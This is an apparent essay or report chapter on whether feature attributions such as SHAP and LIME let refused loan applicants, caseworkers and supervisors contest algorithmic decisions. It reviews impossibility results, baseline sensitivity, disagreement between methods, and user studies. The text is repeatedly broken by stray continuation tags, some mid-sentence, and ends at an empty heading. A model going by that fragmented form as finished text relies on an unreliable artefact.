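Two models in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) show how much a correct attribution can hide. Both are decision trees trained on the records of 1,000 German credit applicants, 700 of them good risks and 300 bad. The small tree classified 73% of applicants correctly and wrongly rejected 7.1% of the good risks. The large tree classified 68% correctly and wrongly rejected 26.4% of the good risks. Approving everyone would have been correct 70% of the time.

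A cautious lender might still prefer the large tree because, by the same figures, it caught about 55% of the bad risks, while the small tree caught about 27%. Someone has to decide which mistakes matter more, and that person needs these percentages. An attribution for a rejected applicant would include none of them, even if it described either tree faithfully.

Discrimination is also a pattern across people. Gilpin and colleagues describe Amazon's recruiting tool, which learned to favour men because it was trained on ten years of applications that came mostly from men. An attribution for one rejected woman could list what counted against her, but finding out whether the tool treated women worse requires comparing many women with many men.

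Amarasinghe and colleagues doubt that an attribution alone is enough to spot an unreliable prediction. Even a caseworker who is interested in only one person may also need to know how that person compares with those in the training data, how the model behaves for similar people, and what it relied on in their cases.

### An error somewhere nearby

An attribution might still help the applicant show that a decision is wrong, even if it can't show that the decision is right. Freiesleben and colleagues tested this idea mathematically, starting with two definitions of "wrong".

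Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not. A decision is *normatively correct* if it matches y, meaning that the lender approves her exactly when she would repay. "Normative" here refers to the lender's own aim, not to whether the decision is lawful.

The lender can't observe in advance whether she will repay (y). It can only consider the probability p(x) that someone with her features x will repay, and set a minimum probability τ for approval. Its decision is *epistemically correct* if it approves her when p(x) > τ and refuses her otherwise. Suppose τ is 50% and only 30% of people with her features repay, but she would. Refusing her is then epistemically correct but normatively incorrect.

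In practice the lender doesn't know p(x) either. It applies a model's estimate of p to the features in its files, and both the estimate and the features can contain errors.

How could an explanation expose such an error? Freiesleben and colleagues consider three kinds of explanation, each of which can clash with a rule of thumb:

- Very similar people should get the same decision. A counterfactual explanation clashes with this if a tiny change would reverse the outcome.
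- A change for the better should not count against anyone. LIME clashes with this if, for example, it gives higher income a negative slope.
- Certain facts are enough to settle a case. Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the model nearly always makes the same decision, clashes with this if those conditions lead to the opposite result.

Rules of thumb can fail, since a lender may rightly treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, and a very high income may come from unstable self-employment. But the researchers assume that the rule holds, which is the best case for the explanation. They prove that, for counterfactuals and Anchors, at least one decision within a small distance of the applicant is then epistemically incorrect. For Anchors, the two sets of conditions must also overlap enough. The result for LIME is weaker. If its simple model fits closely enough, some probability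 estimate nearby is wrong, but every decision nearby may still be right.

Their counterexamples show why this is not enough to overturn a decision. Each person has a single feature x between 0 and 1, which is also the person's true chance of repaying. The lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 50%. The model estimates this chance as 2x when x is below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x otherwise, so its estimate falls as x rises above 0.5, even though the true chance keeps rising.

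| x | True chance of repaying | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 20% | 40% | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 26% | 52% | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 60% | 80% | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant at x = 0.20 can complain that the lender approved an almost identical applicant at 0.26. The inconsistency is real, but the mistake was approving the other applicant. At 0.60, LIME reports a slope of −2, although a higher x should help. The slope describes the model perfectly and reveals a real fault, yet the decision is correct. At 0.80, LIME reports the same slope, but the decision is wrong. The applicants at 0.60 and 0.80 therefore can't tell from the slope whether they have grounds to challenge their decisions.

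The researchers found a similar clash in the German credit data. The large tree rejected an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. LIME also gave the size of the loan a positive weight. The explanation doesn't show whether the lender should have approved the smaller request or refused the larger one, although the applicant would have every reason to complain about a result that looks so absurd. The researchers picked the most extreme case among the rejected applicants, so it doesn't indicate how common such clashes are.

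The proofs cover three methods and three rules of thumb. Freiesleben and colleagues believe that other explanations would do no better, but they have not proved it. They expect one variant of Shapley values to do worse than LIME because it depends heavily on the model's outputs for cases very different from the person's.

A bigger limitation is that they ask only whether a decision is wrong by the lender's own standards, and deliberately set discrimination aside. If the law forbids a lender to use an applicant's sex and an attribution shows that it did, she may win a challenge without showing she would have repaid. Górski makes a similar point about a model that discriminates by age. So an attribution can support a challenge when using the feature was itself unlawful. For ordinary mistakes, an applicant needs other evidence, such as a wrong entry in her file or a relevant fact the model ignored.

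### What people add to the numbers

Defenders of explanations can reply that people are supposed to judge the decision, using the explanation and what they already know. Selbst and Barocas agree that people usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a rule to a judgment about whether it is acceptable. For example, anyone who knew a little about asthma could see that something was wrong with the pneumonia model once they saw what it had learned.

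But they separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow its rules. It is nonintuitive if people can follow the rules but don't understand why they should hold. Attributions help with the first problem. If the hospital's model had linked survival to skin cancer instead of asthma, doctors would have known the rule but not what to make of it. Machine learning is valuable largely because it finds patterns that people would not have thought of, so a strange pattern may be a mistake or a discovery.

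People also accept intuitive explanations too easily. Selbst and Barocas cite a finding that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed longer in their jobs. An executive at the company suggested that such people make active, informed choices, which may or may not be the reason. While writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about whether the wolves or the huskies had been standing in the snow and had to look it up, though they would have found either version convincing.

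The reply therefore helps validators and supervisors much more than applicants. A model error somewhere near an applicant's case gives her weak grounds for appeal, but validators and supervisors are looking for such errors. They can investigate the model, compare its predictions with outcomes and have it corrected, as the researchers did with asthma. When the pattern is merely strange, they have to ask how and why the developers built the model that way, which is why Selbst and Barocas want developers to document their choices.

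### Enough for a credit notice

Another reply is that the law sometimes requires only what an attribution can provide. Selbst and Barocas, though otherwise critical, accept that techniques for extracting the most important factors could help lenders comply with existing credit law.

This seems right for American refusal notices if the attribution is accurate, because the notices need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The city's attribution, measured against applicants who only just passed, ranks missed payments first and income second, as does the official method for points tables.

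So the notice requires little. Selbst and Barocas also describe a Federal Reserve bulletin recommending that lenders use only features that have a "nexus" with creditworthiness, to avoid breaking the fair lending laws. An attribution can identify the features, but the lender has to establish the nexus in some other way. A French authority or an Italian ministry that sent citizens the same two reasons would still have to give them the legal basis for the decision.

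### Is part of an answer better than none?

Perhaps this is asking too much, since every explanation leaves something out. Cardiff University's blog post *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* gives the example of a driver who explains that the engine died because he forgot to press the clutch. His explanation is genuine even though it omits nearly all the mechanics. Engineers likewise use Newtonian physics to explain why a bridge will collapse under a certain load, although later physics has refined it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, similarly argues that explaining an automated decision does not necessarily depend on the public understanding how algorithms work.

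Simplification is harmless in these examples because the driver still names the cause and knows what to do next time. But the city's attribution leaves out the threshold, which decided the case, and keeps a comparison with the average applicant that nobody asked for.

Several critics think that such partial answers can do harm. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people get the illusion of a remedy instead of real help. They think that meaningful information is more feasible to produce than people commonly suppose, and that this makes the illusion worse. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, call post hoc explanations "fool's gold" and think they have very little value for policymakers who want transparency. They recommend interpretable models where appropriate, but admit that these may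 be less accurate. Interpretable models would help with faithfulness, but most of the gaps remain even for the loan formula, which is already as readable as a model can be.

Comparing a partial answer with no answer has also become less relevant. In 2018, Selbst and Barocas noted that if the GDPR required no explanation, as Wachter and her colleagues believed, counterfactuals offered "more than literally nothing, which is not saying much". Since the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment, an organisation whose decision the GDPR covers can no longer defend a partial answer by saying that it owed the person no explanation.

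A partial answer can still be useful if the recipient knows which question it answers. The city could send the applicant her three numbers and explain that they compare her with last year's average applicant. It could then state separately what the threshold was, which rule the office applied and how to appeal. If the city instead calls the numbers "the reasons for our decision", she may spend the appeal period trying to work out why three years at one address would have been worse than four, and never learn that she was 16 points short.

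## How far can an official rely on an attribution being accurate?

The loan formula is simple enough that anyone can check a SHAP calculation by hand, but the city office can still get a different main reason for the same refusal by changing the baseline. With a black-box model, an official also has to ask which method produced the explanation, whether an equally good model would have given other reasons, and whether the explanation describes the model at all.

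### Two groups who just passed

The office has so far compared the refused applicant with people who scored exactly 50, the pass mark. Suppose there are only a few of them, so the office widens the group to everyone who scored between 50 and 54. On average, these people earned €3,500 a month, had missed two payments and had lived at their address for three years, which gives an average score of 52. The applicant's attributions are now:

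- Income: 10 × (2 − 3.5) = −15
- Missed payments: −6 × (3 − 2) = −6
- Years at address: 3 × (4 − 3) = +3

They add up to −18, which is exactly 34 − 52.

| Baseline | Income | Missed payments | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's average applicant (59 points) | −10 | −12 | −3 | −25 |
| Applicants who scored exactly 50 | −10 | −12 | +6 | −16 |
| Applicants who scored 50 to 54 (average 52) | −15 | −6 | +3 | −18 |

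The main reason has changed from missed payments to income, although the formula and the applicant are the same. If the applicant is told that the main reason is missed payments, she may wait for her record to improve, but if she is told it is income, she may look for extra work.

American credit law seems to allow all three baselines. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, describes applicants who only just passed as those "at or slightly above the minimum passing score", but doesn't define "slightly". The lender may also calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it.

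Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, give a more extreme example with invented data on two population groups. They explained the same decision by the same model twice, first with one group as the baseline and then with both. The attribution moved almost entirely from one feature to the other. They point out that nobody has clear criteria for choosing the comparison group in lending. An official who is shown an attribution can at least ask which baseline was used.

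### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms who regularly used LIME, SHAP or similar methods. Twenty-two of them almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results disagree. They objected when methods picked different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not when only the numbers differed, because they knew that the methods use different scales. One data scientist had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal or against it.

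The researchers then applied six methods to models trained on four datasets. One model was a neural network that predicted COMPAS scores, which estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 10 sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top words in the same position. For images, LIME and SHAP ranked whole regions of a photograph similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (identical rankings would give 1). But two gradient methods that ranked single pixels had a correlation of 0.001, which is almost no relationship.

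In a further study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions and chose which to rely on when the two explanations disagreed. About a third of the time, they justified the choice by the method's theory or publication date. Another third of the time, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better. Choosing by intuition is worrying in an auditor, who is supposed to find things nobody expected.

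Krishna and colleagues also report that when explanations disagreed at work, 86% of respondents either used personal rules of thumb to resolve the disagreement or did not know how to resolve it. That figure is based on only 14 people, of whom seven had rules of thumb, five had no answer and two tried to measure faithfulness.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. For the loan applicant's income, LIME gave +10 and SHAP gave −10, and both were right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that disagreement is informative only if the methods share a baseline and vary the inputs in the same way. An investigator should first check that the methods explain the same output using the same set of features. A raw gradient and a SHAP value are not comparable because they are different quantities. If one method gives a different ranking each time it is run with identical settings, the method is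 unstable. A supervisor with two conflicting explanations should therefore compare the settings before suspecting an error, but a refused applicant will seldom know them.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines the effect of an easily overlooked setting, how a numerical feature such as age is sorted into bands. With three equally wide bands, SHAP's results typically shifted by about 5% of the total attribution, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. Some explanations changed substantially while the prediction stayed almost the same. The top of the ranking never changed. With five or more bands, LIME's results changed no more than they did between repeated runs. These results suggest that an official can rely more on the first few features on a list than on the rest, at least while the organisation keeps the same model.

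### Equally good models, different reasons

Organisations can usually train several models that predict about equally well. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues showed that two models that agreed on 94% of their predictions could have quite different SHAP explanations, even for a person for whom both made the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) measures this on a larger scale, with 93,510 comparisons across 20 datasets. Among pairs of models with equivalent predictions, 76.8% differed on at least one of the top three features, and 8.0% had none of the three in common. Ten repeated runs of SHAP on the same model and input gave identical results, so random error in the calculation did not cause these differences.

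Each of these explanations could be perfectly faithful to its own model, but the reasons in the applicant's letter would still depend partly on which model the office chose. This matters most when an official treats the explanation as a fact about the applicant, such as why she is a poor credit risk, rather than about the model.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that better methods can't remove the problem when features are strongly correlated. Suppose applicants with higher incomes also pay higher rents, and the office trains its model twice. The two versions predict equally well, but one relies more on income and the other more on rent. A *faithful* ranking must put income first for one version and rent first for the other, while a *stable* ranking must give the same order for both. A ranking can be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unranked, which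 means it isn't *complete*. A computer has checked the core proof. The paper also offers regulators a template for disclosing that a ranking is unstable. A refusal letter would probably be more honest if it reported income and rent as tied.

### Explanations of a network that knows nothing

More fundamentally, an explanation may not depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing a trained image network's weights with random numbers, which erases what it has learned, and redrawing the saliency maps. Some methods produced nearly the same maps as before. Raw gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test, but the sharpened version of Grad-CAM failed.

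Inaccurate attributions can look convincing. Some methods would trace the edges of a swimming pool even for a network that had never learned to recognize pools, and the resulting map would probably impress a tax official.

Bordt and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer from medical records with 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a person can't tell whether a model is any good from how sensible its explanations look. This doesn't prove that SHAP misdescribed either model, because a model trained on random labels has still learned something, however useless.

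Randomisation tests are a useful minimum requirement. They can rule out methods whose explanations don't depend on the model, but if two explanations pass, the tests can't show which is better.

### Would a slightly higher income help?

Many people would take a negative attribution for income to mean that a higher income would raise the score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for flexible models such as neural networks, this inference can be no better than a guess. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

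- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the person's output and the baseline's.
- *Linearity*: if the model simply adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have got on its own.

SHAP has both. Two imaginary models that use only income show what goes wrong. The applicant earns €2,000 a month, and the baseline person earns €3,000.

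| | Score at €1,800 | Score at €2,000 | Score at €2,200 | Score at €3,000 | SHAP value for the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 28 | 30 | 32 | 40 | −10 |
| Model B | 32 | 30 | 28 | 40 | −10 |

Completeness forces the SHAP value to be 30 − 40 = −10 in both cases. Yet a small pay rise would help her under model A and hurt her under model B. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, provided the models are flexible enough to bend somewhere further away. They state the result as a limit on any test that relies only on the attribution:

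specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a behaviour when it is present, such as a score that falls as income rises. Specificity is the probability that the test rules the behaviour out when it is absent. Both refer to the least favourable model. Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, a sum of 1, so the attribution adds nothing.

An attribution of zero is just as risky to interpret. A model may respond to small changes in postcode even when the attribution for postcode is zero. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as evidence that some eligibility criteria had no effect on the results.

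This theorem concerns the worst case and does not apply to linear models such as the loan formula. But the researchers also found problems in less contrived cases. In one family of very simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign for a quarter to a half of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight real datasets, five of tables and three of images. For almost all of them, SHAP was close to guessing when used to tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, or whether the output was sensitive to the feature. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images.

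Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. If a model's output never changes faster than its inputs, and changing one feature by 5% can move the output by more than 1%, their formula gives five random trials about a 92% chance of detecting that effect. Checking ten features together takes roughly 20,000 trials for similar confidence, which is still feasible for most models. Answering the loan applicant's question about a particular pay rise takes only one trial.

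### A benchmark with known answers

Researchers seldom know the correct attribution for a real prediction. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (May 2026) avoided this problem by inventing three datasets, each with 20 features, of which only five or six determined the right answer. Katakam trained neural networks on the data and measured how much of each attribution went to irrelevant features, counting only cases the network classified correctly.

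| How the features determine the answer | SHAP | LIME | Katakam's new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| By simple addition | 16% | 17% | 7% |
| Through curves and a few combinations | 41% | 62% | 24% |
| Mostly in combination | 50% | 63% | 40% |

On the hardest task, half of a typical SHAP explanation was about features irrelevant to the right answer. The ranking of the methods deserves some caution, because Katakam, who works at the consumer finance company Credit Karma, designed both the test and the winning method.

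A more important limitation is that the "right answer" is the rule that generated the data, which may differ from what the network learned. On the two harder tasks, the networks fitted their training data perfectly but misclassified about 15% of new cases, so they had probably learned to use some of the irrelevant features. SHAP may have been accurate when it attributed predictions to those features. The percentages therefore combine the explanation's errors with the model's, and an official who reads a single explanation can't separate them either.

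Katakam also tested the methods on two real datasets, one on incomes and one on credit card defaults. For each method, he removed the features that it ranked highest across all the people in the data, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy fell. Accuracy fell by almost the same amount for every method. Overall rankings may therefore be more dependable than explanations of single cases. That would help supervisors more than refused applicants, who need their own case explained.

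### When the explainer has a stake in the answer

Developers debugging their own model want the most revealing explanation they can find, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the customer can't use against it. Bordt and colleagues call the first situation cooperative and the second adversarial, and argue that post hoc explanations are unsuitable in adversarial situations.

A bank could influence an explanation without lying, because it can choose the method, the settings, the baseline and the model itself, and each choice may be defensible. For a typical black-box model of German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Other researchers have shown that organisations can deliberately make an unfair model's explanations look harmless, but on this argument ordinary choices already let them get an explanation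 that suits them.

Bordt and colleagues accept the objection that the methods disagree only because they measure different things, but reply that this is what gives the bank a choice. In their view, a complicated model has no single true reason for its output that an explanation could get right or wrong.

Organisations can choose explanations that suit them, but that doesn't show that any of them do. Regulators could limit this choice by prescribing the method and the baseline, although a bank would still choose the model. A city office also has a decision to defend once an applicant appeals, even though it may seem less likely than a bank to act as an opponent.

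### Who can check an explanation?

A person's access to the model limits what they can verify. Bordt and colleagues consider one examiner who can only run the model and another who can also see its code and training data. Applicants usually have much less access.

| Who checks | What they have | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant | One explanation of one decision | Whether the facts about her are right |
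| Applicants who pool their letters | Many decisions and explanations | Whether similar people received similar decisions and reasons |
| An examiner who can run the model | The decision and explanation for any case she invents | Whether the explanations fit the model's behaviour, and whether the model treats groups differently |
| An examiner who also has the code and training data | Everything the developer used | Whether the organisation set up the explanation method properly |

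Even with full access, an examiner can't prove that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another. Bordt and colleagues therefore advise anyone who can run the model to ignore the organisation's explanations and test the model's decisions directly. This is good advice for finding discrimination, but somebody still needs to check the explanations because applicants will use them to decide whether to appeal.

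The law does little to provide the necessary access. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, writes that the GDPR grants "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". He argues that organisations both produce and select what people see because the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment excluded technical information such as the formula, and that this could make independent checks almost impossible. He also expects organisations to gain time by sending disputed material to already overloaded supervisory authorities.

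His phrase slightly overstates the law, since the court asked for the procedure "actually applied" and the American commentary explicitly requires accurate reasons. But he is largely right in practice, because a duty to be accurate has little force if nobody outside the organisation can tell when it has been broken. The American bureau had partly addressed this problem in the footnote where it said it expected lenders to validate approximate explanations, but it has withdrawn that guidance. Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) had already warned in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that such duties could turn into box-ticking, with legal thresholds replacing scientific standards.

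### Several imperfect tests together

Financial supervisors know about these weaknesses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy, instability and the lack of an accepted way to measure correctness among the limits of explanation methods. They also cite guidance suggesting that insurers could deploy complex AI systems, provided they use tools such as LIME or Shapley values and recognise the tools' limitations.

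O'Shaughnessy offers the best defence of using several explanation methods together. SR 11-7, the American guidance in force until April 2026, advised banks to use a variety of statistical tests because one is rarely sufficient. O'Shaughnessy argues that this advice applies equally well to explanation methods, since several individually inconclusive pieces of evidence could together justify a decision about a model.

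*XALIGN* (2026), which presents a tool for comparing explanations visually, gives some support to this view. On German credit data, different methods showed similar patterns for the loan's length and size and for the state of the applicant's checking account. Where methods disagree, the cause may be that features interact or that the data contain few people similar to the applicant, and a reviewer could check for either.

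Agreement between methods is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, though. LIME and SHAP both feed altered inputs to the model, so they may share the same faults. Katakam calls agreement a circular measure of quality because it rewards methods for resembling each other. Developers can also produce agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that explanation methods disagree less, and a reviewer who didn't know about this training could mistake the result for independent confirmation.

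O'Shaughnessy's defence works for an expert who can run the model, choose the methods and baselines, and follow up anything suspicious. For example, if SHAP and LIME both attribute a lending model's decisions largely to address, a validator can change the addresses in past applications, see which decisions change, and compare refusal rates between ethnic groups. If the attributions were misleading, she will find out and will have lost only some time.

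Relying on an attribution is much harder to defend when someone has to treat it as the final answer. A supervisor can't safely base a pass-or-fail ruling on a ranking that would change with the baseline. A refused applicant has even less to go on, because she receives only one explanation from the office that turned her down and can't run the model to check it.

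## Do explanations help caseworkers and citizens in practice?

An explanation can be accurate and still be no use to the person who reads it. Researchers have tried explanations on fraud analysts, employment counsellors, police officers and several thousand consumers. The results are mostly disappointing, but the studies did not all measure the same thing. At the loan office, an explanation might have four different effects on a caseworker:

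- She likes it, meaning that she finds it helpful or feels surer of her decision.
- She understands the system better and can say, for instance, which feature counted most.
- She decides better, so that more of the office's loans go to people who repay.
- She spots an error, such as a payment that the file lists as missed although the applicant made it.

People can understand an explanation without spotting a mistake in the result. In *Better Together? The Role of Explanations in Supporting Novices* (2024), participants answered questions about Harald, a fictional 49-year-old waiter looking for work after knee surgery. The questions included what support he would receive and whether he could correct the data about him. Someone could answer them all correctly without noticing that Harald's score was wrong.

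### Three fraud analysts and 3,500 transactions

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran one of the most realistic tests of the standard methods, reported in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. They worked with an online retailer whose model gives every transaction a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves most transactions below 500 and rejects most above 617. Professional analysts review those in between and can approve them, decline them or pass them to a senior colleague.

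The three analysts available for this work reviewed 500 transactions in each of seven conditions. In one they saw only the transaction data, and in another they also saw the model's score. In three more, they saw the data, the score and the six most important features according to LIME, SHAP or a similar method called TreeInterpreter. The last two conditions were placebos, in which the "explanation" listed random features or obviously irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

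Counting correct decisions would treat a blocked $20 order and a missed $2,000 fraud as equally bad. The researchers therefore measured the share of possible revenue that the analysts' mistakes cost the retailer. With the values they chose after consulting the analysts, the formula is:

revenue lost = (0.8 × blocked legitimate sales + 3 × approved frauds) / (4 × all legitimate sales)

Each term is a total in dollars. A legitimate sale counts at four times its value because the customer will probably come back and spend about three times that amount. Blocking the sale costs only 0.8 times its value, since many customers pay another way and most stay with the shop.

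| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Time per transaction | Correct decisions | Analyst "sure" of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 77% | 12% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82% | 24% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 82% | 27% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 81% | 33% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83% | 36% |
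| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 83% | Similar to the score alone |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81% | Similar to the score alone |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Much of the time saved came from passing fewer cases to senior colleagues, with the researchers counting each referral as ten minutes. The score had no significant effect on revenue, because the mistakes it prevented were mostly blocked sales, which cost less than other mistakes.

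Adding an explanation did not significantly improve the analysts' decisions on any measure, and random features helped them about as much as real ones. SHAP and TreeInterpreter also made the analysts significantly slower. Yet the analysts felt more confident with genuine explanations, significantly so with LIME and TreeInterpreter.

The experiment had only three analysts and, at a fraud rate of 15%, about 75 frauds per condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with genuine explanations. This difference is not significant, but it gives no reason to think the explanations helped them catch fraud. All three went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may explain some of the changes in speed.

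An earlier experiment with the same methods and analysts had found more benefit from explanations. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) reported that explanations restored much of the accuracy the analysts lost when they saw the score. But half the transactions in that experiment were fraudulent, far more than in real life, and the researchers treated every mistake as equally costly.

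Amarasinghe and colleagues also criticise a well-known study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery better when they saw a model's prediction with a SHAP explanation than when they saw neither. Nobody saw the prediction without the explanation, so the whole improvement may have come from the prediction.

### When the explanation contradicts the caseworker

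Public caseworkers usually have their own ideas about which facts matter. An experiment at a public employment service in the European Union found that explanations were less useful when they contradicted those ideas than when they agreed with them, even though a contradiction could make a caseworker think again.

In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) studied job-centre counsellors who have to judge whether a newly registered person is likely to be out of work for a year or more. Counsellors at six centres saw a model's risk score and could overrule it. At three of the centres, 79 counsellors also saw six features picked out by SHAP, while the 77 counsellors at the other three saw only the score. The researchers later checked who had stayed unemployed.

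The counsellors made worse decisions when the explanation showed a feature whose effect they believed to be different from what the model found. For example, the model associated a college education with a higher risk of long unemployment, while a counsellor might well expect a lower one. Wan and colleagues think that such a conflict draws attention to one feature and away from the rest of the file. They randomised job centres rather than individual counsellors, so differences between six offices could explain part of the result.

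Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, tested whether explanations affect Dutch police officers' trust in AI recommendations. They gave 124 officers up to three invented incidents (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing). The officers had to choose one of two places to go to help seal off the area, and a mock AI system recommended one, sometimes with a reason. The officers trusted and followed advice that matched their own judgment and stuck to their own view when the advice conflicted with it. Explanations had no effect on their trust. This is reassuring when the system is wrong and the officer is right, but a well-explained system may do little to correct an officer's mistakes.

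### Child protection with an unexplained score

In *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) designed explanations with child-welfare screeners in Colorado, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The screeners had five to ten minutes for each case and spent much of it weighing facts that raised the risk against facts that lowered it. Of the five displays the researchers built, a list of each factor's contribution to the score seemed the most useful, probably because it resembled how the screeners already worked. Thirteen screeners took part in the final study, which did not test whether the list helped them choose the right families to investigate.

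*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a Colorado county that measured what happened to the children. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to send an investigator. For randomly chosen families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The workers knew what kinds of data the model used, but not why a particular score was high or low.

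The trial covered 4,681 children. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. An index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment was also lower, by 0.05 standard deviations, although this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The teams investigated about as many families as before but chose them better, and they didn't simply pick the families with the highest scores. Judging by their notes, they spent more of the discussion on changes in the family's circumstances, which the model had little data on.

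No group in the trial received an explanation, so the trial can't show whether explanations would have reduced injuries further or hindered the caseworkers. But the result suggests that caseworkers can use a score well without software explaining it.

Caseworkers may also ignore many scores, whether or not they are explained. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found from verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to extreme ones. Some agencies encourage attention to extreme scores. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), workers need a supervisor's approval to leave a report uninvestigated if its foster-care score is 18 or more. Explaining a mid-range score may not matter much if caseworkers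 weren't going to act on it.

### What 8,860 consumers made of a credit decision

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note for the United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority, reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers asked 8,860 adults to imagine that they had applied for credit. Participants chose whether to accept or challenge each of five decisions, and earned money for correct answers.

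Two of the decisions were correct. The other three were wrongful refusals:

- The lender's data included a debt collection that the applicant had never had.
- The algorithm looked only at a past debt collection and ignored good signs, including an income of £180,000.
- The algorithm failed to consider relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

All participants saw the applicant's profile and one of four explanations. The *data overview* listed all the data available to the algorithm, their sources and the average for past applicants. The *feature list* showed only the features the algorithm used, with their importance and direction, much as an attribution does. The third explanation combined these two, and the fourth also included the exact decision rule.

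| Outcome | Data overview | Feature list | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Liking:* found the information sufficient | 62% | 74% | 75% | 78% |
| *Liking:* felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |
| *Understanding:* knew the most important feature | 67% | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| *Understanding:* knew what role the algorithm played | 46% | 41% | 45% | 34% |
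| *Deciding:* correct judgments over all five cases | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| *Spotting an error:* wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| *Spotting an error:* reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| *Spotting an error:* relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

People who saw the exact rule were the most likely to find the information sufficient, but they made the worst judgments. The last two columns differ only in the rule, so comparing them isolates its effect. Adding the rule cut the share of people who spotted the reliance on one feature from 71% to 59%.

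Belton and colleagues suggest that people who see how an algorithm works start checking whether it followed its logic and stop asking whether the logic is any good. If the office sends the loan applicant the formula, for example, she can confirm her score but may not ask why a hardship fund rewards high incomes.

Factual mistakes were much easier to spot. More than nine in ten people noticed the incorrect data whichever explanation they saw. The feature list helped slightly, perhaps because it had fewer entries to check.

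Every group in the experiment received an explanation, so it compares explanations with each other and not with having none. The researchers used a simplified model of who would miss payments to decide which refusals were "wrong", and participants had to guess from a profile whether a refusal was wrong. A real applicant knows her own finances far better and has more reason to look for mistakes.

### From spotting an error to contesting it

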